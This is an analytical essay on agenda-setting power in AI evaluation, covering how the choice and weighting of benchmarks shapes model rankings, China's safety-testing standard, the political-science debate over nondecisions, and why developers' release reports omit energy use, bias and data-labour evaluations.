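*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a chair who can choose a new proposal in each round can get a result that a fixed list of proposals would prevent. In its example, three voters choose among policies w, x, y and z. The current policy is z and the chair wants w. Majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x, but all three voters prefer z to w. With a fixed list, the chair can get only x. With three rounds and a free choice in each, the chair proposes y, then x, then w, and wins every vote.

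Before the first vote, all the members can work out that the chair will use the two remaining rounds to reach w if they accept y, or x if they reject it. A majority prefers w to x, so it votes for y, knowing that this will lead to w.

The chair always gets her favourite policy, given enough rounds, if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call such problems manipulable. Decisions with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable, while those with one or two typically are not. A chair can therefore gain power by bundling issues. This complicates efforts to make benchmark suites cover more values, because a committee that bargains over privacy, fairness, accuracy and energy use as one package may give its chair more power than a committee that settles them separately.

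Other theorists have found that a chair has much less power when the group can always reopen its decisions, so a chair may want to invent a deadline.

Letting more people make proposals does not necessarily spread power. Bernheim and colleagues found that when members of a group compete over who gets what and take turns making proposals, the last proposer effectively dictates the result if enough members have a turn. A consultation that invites everyone to suggest tests could leave just as much power with whoever drafts the final version.

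These theorems about ideal committees show who could have power under given rules, but an observer would still have to check whether anyone used it.

### How the choice of tests picks the winner

A setter who publishes a ranking doesn't need any votes. Suppose three models have these scores on coding, refusal of harmful requests, and equal treatment of social groups:

| Model | Coding | Refusal | Equal treatment | Average of first two | Average of all three |
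|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | 60 | 50 | 75 | 66.7 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 55 | **77.5** | 70 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 95 | 62.5 | **73.3** |

Model A ranks first if the ranking counts only coding, B if it also counts refusal, and C if it counts all three tests. The scores are accurate in every case. However, whoever chooses among these tests cannot put a model first if another model beats it on all of them.

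*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) showed on several widely used benchmarks that choosing different tasks can change which method appears to be best. The word "lottery" fits when people choose tests without knowing how the models will score. A developer writing a launch announcement usually knows its own scores already, so its choice of tests is closer to agenda control.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) treats tests as voters and models as candidates. Some rankings average the scores, while others combine each test's ranking of the models, and the two methods can produce different results. In the example, C has the best average, but B beats A on two of the three tests and beats C on two of the three.

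With methods that use only the order, adding weak models can also change the winner. If each model gets one point for every rival it beats on each test, B gets 4 points, C gets 3 and A gets 2. If two weak models are then added, D with scores of 50, 50 and 80, and E with 45, 45 and 75, C overtakes B by 9 points to 8. This happens even though C beats both new models on every test, so nobody has a reason to choose either. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that every reasonable method of combining orders has some flaw of this kind.

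Zhang and Hardt found that, in existing benchmarks, the more the tests differ in how they rank models, the more the overall ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant. This is a drawback of covering more values, because a fairness test adds the most information when it ranks models differently from the coding tests, which is also when it makes a single ranking least stable. Publishing separate scores avoids the problem, but readers then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

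A newer method does without explicit weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, even though no model had taken every test. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 known scores. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

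Although nobody sets a weight for coding here, the choice of benchmarks still matters because a subject with many scores affects the estimates more than a subject with few. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. If more capable models were no fairer than others, adding a fairness test would hardly affect the result, because its α would tend to be near zero.

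### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a widely watched ranking of language models. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for 25%. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, and a small correction followed in November. Artificial Analysis also publishes the weights of earlier versions, so outsiders can see exactly what changed:

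| Test | What models do | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks from 44 occupations | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business apps | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 10% | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 10% | 10% |
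| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10% (harder version) |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts without inventing any | 15% | 15% (revised) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 10% | 10% (refined version) |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |

Two new tests took over 30% of the weight. Artificial Analysis wrote two of the nine tests itself, and those two also carry 30%.

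The ranking at launch depended on which tests the index included and how it weighted them. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, but six different models came first on at least one test. Opus beat Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode, and Astra beat Opus by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would erase a one-point lead. An index made only of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 overall, in first place.

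Kimi was the best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, although its own weights were not yet available. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between these models and the leader had grown from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. But Raschka (2026) warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the suite as well as in the models. Terminal-Bench-Science and the refined Humanity's Last Exam account for about 7 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus. Open-weight models did trail by 12 points on the new suite, but the wider gap is weak evidence that they had got worse relative to their rivals.

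The company also controls when the index is updated. When it released an interim version in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. That reason is sensible, as are the reasons for other choices. For example, the company removed 30 of 70 questions from the harder physics test because seven leading models had solved them at every attempt, so the questions no longer distinguished between the best models. But the company had to look at the scores to decide which questions to remove, and a less scrupulous publisher could use the same information to favour a particular model.

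Private questions make such choices harder to check. They now make up 60% of the index, counting tests whose answers are secret. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the tests, but also outsiders from seeing everything the tests cover.

The index gives no weight to equal treatment, privacy or the refusal of harmful requests. *AI Model Evaluations*, which also lists Artificial Analysis' tests outside the index, mentions none of the three in its test descriptions. The index does give 5% of its weight to not inventing facts, and a model gets no credit for an AutomationBench task if it breaks one of that task's rules. An index of intelligence can reasonably leave out fairness, but the omission becomes a problem when a buyer relies on the index to decide which model is best overall.

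### China's rules for testing AI services

China's government has much more control over the tests that companies must pass. A national standard on the safety of generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. The most recent English translation is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, gender, age and health. The other 14 cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

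The state does not write the questions. Each provider builds its own question bank, and an appendix sets out minimum sizes:

| Part of the bank | Minimum |
|---|---|
| All questions on the 31 risks | 2,000 |
| Each risk on core values or discrimination | 50 |
| Each other risk | 20 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 |

The minimums for the separate risks add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can choose the topics of the remaining 870. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank for people and at least 1,000 for software to mark.

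The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the refusal bank and no more than 5% of those it should answer, which must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, image and history. The state's choice of tests therefore prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses all political questions or one that discusses them openly. The model has to answer many of them without, for example, harming the national image.

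The scoring rule is looser than the long list of risks suggests, because the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. If a provider writes 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 on gender discrimination, a model that fails all 50 and passes everything else would be expected to score 97.5%. Putting a value in a compulsory suite guarantees that somebody tests for it, but a model can pass the suite while doing very badly on that value.

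The setter model fits this case fairly well, because companies cannot amend the standard and have a bad default. An earlier version, ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, required providers to submit a safety assessment when they filed their services with the authorities. The current standard also supports the filing process. If a company cannot launch without complying, it will accept almost any list of risks to avoid that default.

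However, companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard alongside government bodies and universities, so the state does not set the agenda alone. The standard puts the 90% pass rate in its main text but the question-bank sizes and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET adds that fierce competition in the Chinese AI industry makes it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures.

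The standard also complicates the contrast between open and state-controlled evaluation. It requires every provider's question bank to include at least 450 questions on discrimination, which the Artificial Analysis index gives no weight. But the list that protects people from discrimination also protects the state from criticism. An agenda setter with enough power to make companies test for a neglected value can also use that power for its own purposes. The European Union faces a milder version of this problem with its list of systemic risks.

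### Readers without votes, setters with rivals

McKelvey's theorem and its successors apply only where a group votes, as a standards committee might. They don't apply to an index, because its readers don't vote on it. Artificial Analysis can change its weights without anyone's approval, and anyone who dislikes them can ignore the ranking.

The default in an index is also the publisher's weights, which readers get if they don't look for anything else, whereas in the setter model the default is what people get when they turn an offer down. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* invites readers to build a custom benchmark or use a tool that recommends models according to their priorities, which it lists as intelligence, speed and cost.

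Competition is a bigger departure from the theory. In the earlier example, suppose a second developer offers the buyer a suite with 30% on social impacts. The first then has to offer more than its preferred 10%, and if both care more about making the sale than about what the suite contains, they will keep raising the share towards 50%. This happens only if the buyer compares the suites and can turn down either developer.

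Indexes also compete, but largely over how to measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits a curve, while Artificial Analysis sets weights. An index from Vals AI weights economic sectors by their contribution to American GDP, according to a comparison by Vyas. Finance contributes about $2 trillion and law about $360 billion, so finance counts more than five times as much. A value such as equal treatment has no sector of its own, so it can affect the total only through the tests for finance, law or another industry.

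Competing developers help the buyer only if at least one of them offers something different. If every developer offers 10%, a buyer who wants 50% gets 10%, however many developers there are. A value that no developer, curator or committee member proposes never reaches an agenda setter.

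## Nondecisions: what they are and whether they can be observed

People often don't make proposals they expect to fail. Gatekeeping blocks a proposal after someone makes it, but in the early 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power can also work earlier, by keeping a complaint from becoming a proposal. They called the result a nondecision. Their critics replied that nobody can observe something that did not happen, and the two sides argued for more than a decade.

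### Counting wins in New Haven

In the 1950s the sociologists Floyd Hunter and C. Wright Mills claimed that small elites dominated American politics. Robert Dahl objected in 1958 that neither had tested the claim on specific decisions. According to Lukes (2005) in *Power*, Dahl thought a test required a well-defined elite, a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite's preferences conflicted with those of other groups, and evidence that the elite regularly won.

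Dahl then studied New Haven, Connecticut, for his book *Who Governs?* (1961). He examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and recorded whose proposals succeeded and who vetoed other people's proposals. Different people won in each area, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city, a view known as pluralism. An attraction of his method is that other researchers can check who won.

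Bachrach and Baratz objected that a record of open disputes leaves out issues that were kept from being raised. If a city's business leaders could keep a new tax from being raised, there would be no vote for them to win, and they would seem to have no power over the issue. Dahl thought that almost any dissatisfied group would find a politician to speak for it. Lukes replied that Dahl studied only groups that had gained a hearing, not those that had tried and failed to get one.

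Dahl's method was broader than his critics suggested. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that successful proposals and vetoes were only one of Dahl's six measures of influence. Wolfinger (1971), in *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, adds that Dahl also counted proposals that passed without opposition. Dahl therefore looked for power outside open conflicts too, but neither point shows how to study proposals that nobody made.

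### A grievance, a bias and a missing issue

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, define a nondecision-making situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules, power relations or instruments of force "effectively prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues". A nondecision therefore requires a grievance and something that keeps it from becoming an issue. Until the issue forms, it is latent.

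They called whatever holds the grievance back the "mobilization of bias", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. He wrote in 1960 that every organisation encourages some conflicts and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." For example, a committee that considers only proposals with a cost estimate favours issues whose costs are easy to estimate, even if it adopted the rule for a different reason.

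In a nondecision, a question never comes before the body that could decide it. A city council that debates a smoke ordinance and rejects or postpones it has made a decision not to act, which Dahl's method would record.

Bachrach and Baratz's example comes from a small American town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman described in 1958 and called "Springdale". The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Their decision to keep quiet was the only one anybody made about the grievances. Bachrach and Baratz say that the town's leaders sustained the bias that silenced the administrators, "even if indirectly and unconsciously".

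The example also shows how they answer the objection that nondecisions cannot be observed. Researchers cannot observe a debate that never took place, but they can learn what bothered the administrators, why they said nothing, and how the town made decisions.

### Acting on an expected response

The administrators' silence illustrates what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions, by which people adjust their behaviour to the response they expect. This can make it hard to tell who has power. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. Congress passes every one, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress, and it may show that Congress has power over the president.

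The two sides disagreed over such a case in New Haven. The Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent citizens, never opposed Mayor Richard Lee's urban renewal plans. Dahl took this as one sign among many that business leaders did not control the programme. Bachrach and Baratz suspected that Lee had proposed only what those leaders would accept.

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, replied that by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation for being under Mayor Lee's control. He also pointed to the size of the programme, which by one measure from 1966 came to $790.25 per resident, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. These figures make it hard to call Lee timid, but they don't show that he was independent, since business leaders may have wanted large-scale redevelopment too. Better evidence on this question would be a plan that Lee wanted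 but dropped because he expected business leaders to object.

Anticipated reactions can also help people who want change. Wolfinger notes that in Springdale itself, the village board adopted measures once a local club had gathered enough support for them, because board members feared they would otherwise face rival candidates at the next election.

### The wider definition of 1970

Bachrach and Baratz revised their definition in *Power and Poverty* (1970), which includes their research on poverty and race in Baltimore. They now defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a latent or open challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. It could stop people from voicing a demand, keep the demand from reaching the body that would decide on it, or wreck the resulting policy when officials carried it out.

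Lukes explains that Bachrach and Baratz changed their definition of a nondecision in response to critics who said that nobody could verify a non-event. Under the 1963 definition, customs and rules could produce a nondecision by themselves. The 1970 definition requires somebody to make a decision, which is an event and may leave a record. It also no longer requires the issue to be absent from the agenda. If a council debates a smoke ordinance in public and rejects it to protect its own interests, it makes a nondecision in the 1970 sense but not in the 1963 sense.

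Wolfinger complained that a decision-maker now seemed to commit a nondecision "every time he wins". The book's examples from Baltimore included conservative appointments to city boards, but also liberal majorities on city task forces. It even counted a business association's support for racial integration, on the grounds that this support widened the split between middle-class and militant Black residents.

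In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) found the 1970 definition too narrow in another way, because the bias in a set of rules can also work against the people in charge. Both criticisms are right, since the 1970 definition includes ordinary political victories and leaves out biases that nobody directs. The 1963 definition is therefore better for finding issues that never formed, although it is harder to apply.

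### Whether the evidence can ever be good enough

The first of Wolfinger's three objections to research on nondecisions is that it makes unrealistic assumptions about political life. For example, Bachrach and Baratz assumed that a community's rules consistently benefit the same people. Wolfinger observed that procedures that let more people take part can also protect inequality, and pointed to a California referendum that repealed a fair-housing law.

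His second objection is that the necessary data are hard or impossible to collect. Bachrach and Baratz themselves warned that asking people directly would achieve little, because they might be unaware of a nondecision, want to conceal it or be preoccupied with their defeat. They surveyed Baltimore's residents but barely used the results in their book.

The third is that even the data researchers can collect do not support sensible conclusions about who has power. One reason is that people with a real grievance may do nothing even if nobody is stopping them. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that staying out of politics can be rational because one person's effort rarely changes the result.

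Wolfinger concluded that the concept of nondecisions was superfluous, since political scientists were already studying the effects of electoral rules and political upbringing without it. Such studies don't need the word, but a study that compares existing policies can easily miss a grievance that never led to a policy anywhere.

Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, had already asked what evidence could count against the theory. If an elite wins open fights, the theory's supporters can say it has power. If there are no fights, they can say the elite must have suppressed them, and if the public agrees with the elite, they can say the agreement must be false. No observation could refute a theory used in this way. Merelman called its supporters "neo-elitists", although Stone (2006) describes Bachrach and Baratz's position as neither elitist nor pluralist.

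Merelman also doubted that an elite could rely on its reputation forever. He thought people base their expectations mainly on how others have used power before. If he was right, researchers who claim that a group silenced its critics through fear should usually be able to find an earlier use of power that made the critics afraid.

Bachrach and Baratz's book answers part of this criticism. It says that if researchers find no conflict, open or hidden, they must presume that people agree. A claim that a nondecision occurred therefore requires evidence that somebody had a grievance, and fails without it.

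Debnam mainly objected that the concept mixes covert control, in which somebody deliberately suppresses an issue, with mobilization of bias, which may be nobody's doing. He thought that ordinary studies of decisions could deal with covert control, and that inaction involved power only if somebody intended it. Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, replied that he contradicted himself by saying both that researchers could observe such acts and that the acts were unobservable non-events.

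Their reply identifies a weakness in Debnam's argument but does not refute his distinction. A researcher needs something like a memo or a witness to prove that somebody secretly blocked an issue, but has to show how a rule affects different kinds of issue to prove that it is biased.

### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to observe a nondecision is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with equally dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

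Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted on pollution. US Steel did not openly campaign against pollution control in Gary and avoided taking a clear position. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue, and later influenced the ordinance's content.

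He then used interviews with leaders in 51 American cities to see whether the pattern held elsewhere. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The design fits a method that Frey (1971) recommended in *Comment* for studying issues that fail to appear, which is to establish through theory or comparison that an issue was to be expected and then look for what blocked it. East Chicago gives a reason to expect an ordinance in Gary, so the 13-year delay needs an explanation. Researchers can observe that delay, even though they cannot observe debates that never took place.

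The reason for Gary's delay is less certain than the delay itself. Gary differed from East Chicago in both industry and party organisation, and comparing only these two cities cannot separate the effects of each. The larger sample helps, but Debnam, who admired Crenson's ingenuity, objected that it turned the cities into "statistical artifacts". The sample could show that powerful industry and silence tended to occur together, but not who in a particular city kept quiet, or why.

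Differences between governments could also explain why Gary was slow to act. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, asks why New Jersey built stronger controls after the Second World War while Ohio, an early pioneer, fell behind. Both states were heavily industrialised and worried about their economies, and Szymanski examines the legacy of earlier institutions in each. A similar legacy could have slowed Gary down, for example if it had left the city without officials experienced in drafting and enforcing an ordinance.

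It is also unclear what Gary's steelworkers wanted. Baldwin criticises Lukes for assuming that cleaner air would not have led to job losses there. If it would have, some workers may have accepted the smoke to keep their jobs. Others may have wanted the ordinance but feared that US Steel would punish the city for it. Both groups would have kept quiet, but only the second would have been victims of a nondecision.

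### Grievances that people never form

Bachrach and Baratz looked for people who had a grievance and did not press it. Lukes argues that power can also keep a grievance from forming by shaping what people believe and want. People may accept their position because they think it natural or cannot imagine an alternative. He calls this the third dimension of power, after victory in open conflict and control of the agenda.

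Lukes originally defined power as affecting people in a way that goes against their interests. If they don't complain, a researcher has to identify their "real interests", meaning what they would want if they could choose for themselves. Nelson Polsby, a pluralist, had already warned that this kind of reasoning lets an analyst assign interests to a social class and then accuse its members of "false class consciousness" whenever they disagree.

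Lukes replies that claims about real interests must rest on evidence that could refute them. The people concerned must identify their own interests while relatively free of the power in question. For example, a researcher might predict that residents of a company town would start to object to pollution once the company lost its power over them. If they still didn't object, that would count against the claim about their interests.

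Such opportunities are rare, and the results are hard to interpret because the company's decline might also change how much residents need its jobs, and people who escape one influence usually come under others. Baldwin notes that Lukes has also accepted that people have several interests, which can conflict, and that power can benefit the people subject to it, as seat belt rules do. It is therefore hard to say which of a steelworker's interests is the real one.

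Silence by itself is poor evidence for the third dimension. Lukes quotes a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why people comply with those who dominate them. They may be resisting in secret, get enough in return, or lack the means to rebel. Failing to recognise their own interests is only one of these reasons. Without evidence of a grievance, a researcher may suspect that power has shaped people's wishes, but has not found a nondecision in the 1963 sense.

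### Whether anyone has to intend it

Under the 1963 account of nondecisions, the administrators' silence counted as one even if Springdale's leaders did not intend it. Debnam thought intention was essential. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) debate a related question about the shortage of decent housing for poor and Black residents of American cities. A landlord who discriminates against these residents clearly has power over them. A family that moves to the suburbs may intend no harm, but many such moves reduce the city's tax revenue and make the shortage worse.

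Lukes would keep the word "power" for people and organisations that could have made a difference, even if they did not intend the harm and only failed to act. He worries that powerful people will otherwise escape responsibility by blaming the system. Clarissa Hayward replies that people created the system. For example, American law lets suburbs control their own land use and spend their taxes on their own residents. Since people can change such rules, she wants students of power to examine them whether or not anyone is to blame.

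A nondecision does not have to be intentional, though intention matters for blame. For example, a custom of unanimous votes can silence a minority whatever its founders intended. Researchers still have to show that the custom had this effect.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) make an argument about AI that resembles Hayward's, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice. If popular benchmarks mostly ask about Western facts, for example, a developer gains little by paying for data about other regions. Its models then work less well for people in those regions, although nobody set out to harm them.

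Branford and Kraft also use three categories of structural injustice from the political theorist Maeve McKeown. An injustice is pure if it results from people acting acceptably and without ill intent. It is avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, as when rich states leave people homeless. It is deliberate if those agents maintain the structure for their own gain. Branford and Kraft class the harms of benchmarking as avoidable because the most influential companies could change how the field tests its models.

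That is plausible, but they infer it largely from the companies' resources and influence. They do not trace a case in which a company could have changed a widely used suite but did not. A company that changed its tests alone might also lose ground to rivals that kept the old ones, so several companies may have to act together to fix the problem.

A structural injustice also differs from a nondecision. Branford and Kraft need to show that a pattern of choices harms people, but not that anyone wanted to raise the issue and held back. If developers ignore a value because their incentives favor other things, and nobody has asked them to test for it, the result may be unjust without being a nondecision.

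### Four tests for a nondecision

The disputes over Springdale and Gary suggest four tests for a claim that a missing issue is a nondecision:

1. **A real grievance.** Identifiable people wanted the issue considered, and there is evidence of this from the time. It is not enough that a researcher thinks they should have wanted it.
2. **A feasible measure.** Decision-makers could have adopted something workable at a reasonable cost. In a city this might be an ordinance, and in an evaluation suite it would be a test that measures the value reasonably well.
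3. **An identifiable barrier.** A particular rule, custom, interest or expected reaction kept the issue from coming up. Nobody has to have intended this, but the researcher must connect the barrier to the silence.
4. **A comparable setting where the issue did surface.** The setting should resemble the first one except for the barrier.

Neither of the classic cases clearly passes all four:

| Test | School administrators in Springdale | Air pollution in Gary |
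|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Yes | Probably, but some workers may have preferred jobs to clean air |
| Feasible measure | Unclear, since Bachrach and Baratz name no specific proposal | Yes, an ordinance like East Chicago's |
| Barrier | Yes: the unanimity custom, rural values and the choice of leaders | Probably US Steel's reputation, perhaps together with the party organisation |
| Comparable setting | None given | East Chicago, though its party organisation also differed |

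Some of these tests matter more than others. If nobody had a grievance, or nothing held it back, there was no nondecision. If no workable measure existed, that may be enough to explain why nobody raised the issue, although people with power may also have refused to pay to develop one. A missing comparison is less serious, because a barrier that operates everywhere would keep the issue from surfacing in any setting. The researcher then needs stronger direct evidence, such as testimony from people who considered raising the issue and decided against it.

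## Which missing values are nondecisions: energy use, group bias, data labour and animal welfare

Most reports that developers publish with new models leave out energy use, group bias and the people who label training data, and the first standardised benchmark of harm to animals appeared only in 2025. Of these four gaps, energy use looks most like a nondecision, though there is little evidence about companies' motives. Group bias, by contrast, is openly disputed. The gaps in data labour and, until recently, animal welfare are better described as undone science, sociologists' term for research that affected people want but nobody funds or carries out.

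| | Energy use | Group bias | Data labour | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Yes | Yes, and people press it openly | Yes about working conditions, unclear about AI reports | Yes, from advocates |
| Feasible measure | Yes | Partly, since tests exist but are weak | Partly, since workplace standards exist but no agreed score | Since 2025, with doubts about what scores mean |
| Barrier | Probably fear of bad publicity | Politics, at one company | Companies hold the information | Mainly lack of money and skills |
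| Comparable setting | Meta, universities and non-profits | Third-party tests | None found | Drafting of the EU's AI code |
| Verdict | Probable nondecision | Open conflict | Undone science, nondecision unproven | Undone science until 2025, open campaign since |

### What 186 release reports contain

Most of the evidence on the first three values comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They collected developers' reports on 186 model releases, plus 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. Annotators scored each report or source from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A score of 0 means it contains no evaluation on the topic, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 means enough detail to understand the result properly. For energy use and financial cost, a report also gets a 1 if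 it gives technical details, such as the type of chip, that would help somebody estimate them.

When two annotators scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time. The scores measure disclosure, so a badly biased model can still get a 3 for bias.

| Topic | Release reports that cover it | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
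| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Energy and emissions | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64, but the samples differ. A developer's release report scores zero for every topic it omits, whereas third parties are counted only for the topics they cover. The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later, because the 186 release reports alone average about 0.56. Where a release report did cover a topic, it averaged about 1.7. Omitted topics therefore account for a little over half of the gap between release reports and third-party evaluations, and less detailed coverage accounts for the rest.

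Reuel and colleagues give scores by quarter, some of which contain only a handful of models. Combining the quarters into years gives a steadier picture:

| Year | Reports | Energy | Financial cost | Bias | Sensitive content | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
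| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

### Ten people's explanations

To find out why reporting had declined, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States. The researchers found them through their own contacts and people those contacts suggested.

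The interview guide required interviewers to show charts of the trends before asking why the trends were occurring. This may have led people to give reasons for a decline they had never noticed. One of the researchers then chose which quotes to publish.

Ten interviews can show that a motive exists and that somebody in the industry will admit to it, but not how common it is. They also cannot show that it changed a particular company's reports, because nobody can match the anonymous quotes to reports. Some of the published quotes are about the interviewee's own employer, and these are stronger evidence than the remarks about what "companies" do.

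The guide also included a question about tests that companies had run but not published. Reuel and colleagues quote no answer to it, so companies may have run some of the tests they did not report.

### Energy use

The average energy score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Those averages cover only four and eleven models respectively, but the yearly averages also fell by more than 80%.

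Developers could have continued reporting, since free tools such as CodeCarbon and Carbontracker estimate emissions from a computer's hardware and running time. One interviewee pointed out that emissions also depend on where the data centre is, which some computing providers won't disclose. This makes emissions hard to calculate, but a developer can still publish how much energy it used.

People also wanted the information. Third parties published 154 energy evaluations, and an interviewee who works on evaluation at a company said that if AI is ruining the environment, "that's one of the most important things we should know". But outsiders can do little without the developer's data. The sample contains 101 third-party entries on how Anthropic's models handle sensitive content and none on their energy use.

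The evidence for a barrier comes mainly from another company employee, who said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stay silent because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". This fits Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, since companies would be keeping quiet to avoid criticism they expect. But the employee was speaking about companies in general, and in 2025, two years after most of the fall.

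There are at least three other explanations:

- **Trade secrets.** Details of chips and running time could help rivals work out how a company trained its model. But such details earn credit for financial cost as well as energy, and between 2022 and 2023 the score for financial cost hardly moved while the energy score fell by two-thirds. Secrecy fits the fall between 2024 and 2025 better, because both scores dropped.
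- **New companies.** Mistral and xAI both date from 2023, and none of their 14 releases in the sample scored anything on energy. Their arrival lowered the average without any company changing its behaviour. Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual developers, but the example they describe in most detail, Meta, concerns bias.
- **Low demand.** An interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only if these help to sell the product, affect business measures, or "if regulation forces us". If customers don't ask about energy, a company may drop the subject without fearing anything.

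A large commercial developer can report energy use in detail. Meta's eight releases averaged 2.75 on energy, against 0.29 for OpenAI and zero for Anthropic. But Meta mostly released models that anyone could download, and developers of such models tend to disclose more. Universities and non-profits had about four times companies' odds of a higher energy score, after adjustment for other differences. They also have less to lose from bad publicity.

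Energy use therefore passes the tests for a grievance and a feasible measure, and largely passes the test for a comparable setting. A barrier probably exists, but this has not been proven. If managers discussed publishing the figures and refused, they made an ordinary decision in Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 sense. It would be a nondecision if employees wanted to publish the figures but never proposed it because they knew managers would refuse.

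Missing energy information sometimes appears later. For Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large, it appeared roughly six to eighteen months after release, by which time many customers would already have chosen a model.

### Group bias

One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority, and that "given the current political climate" it is "something we downplay". This is the study's clearest evidence of a motive, because the employee's "we" shows that at least one company downplayed bias for political reasons.

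The company had already taken up the issue and chosen to give it a low priority, so the case does not show a nondecision in the 1963 sense. Only the wider 1970 definition might cover that choice.

Third parties outside the companies have also raised bias, contributing 465 entries on it, three times as many as on energy. CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025), from civil society organisations, objected to how a draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI treated risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. Because people dispute bias openly, Dahl's method of studying who prevails in actual decisions would work well here.

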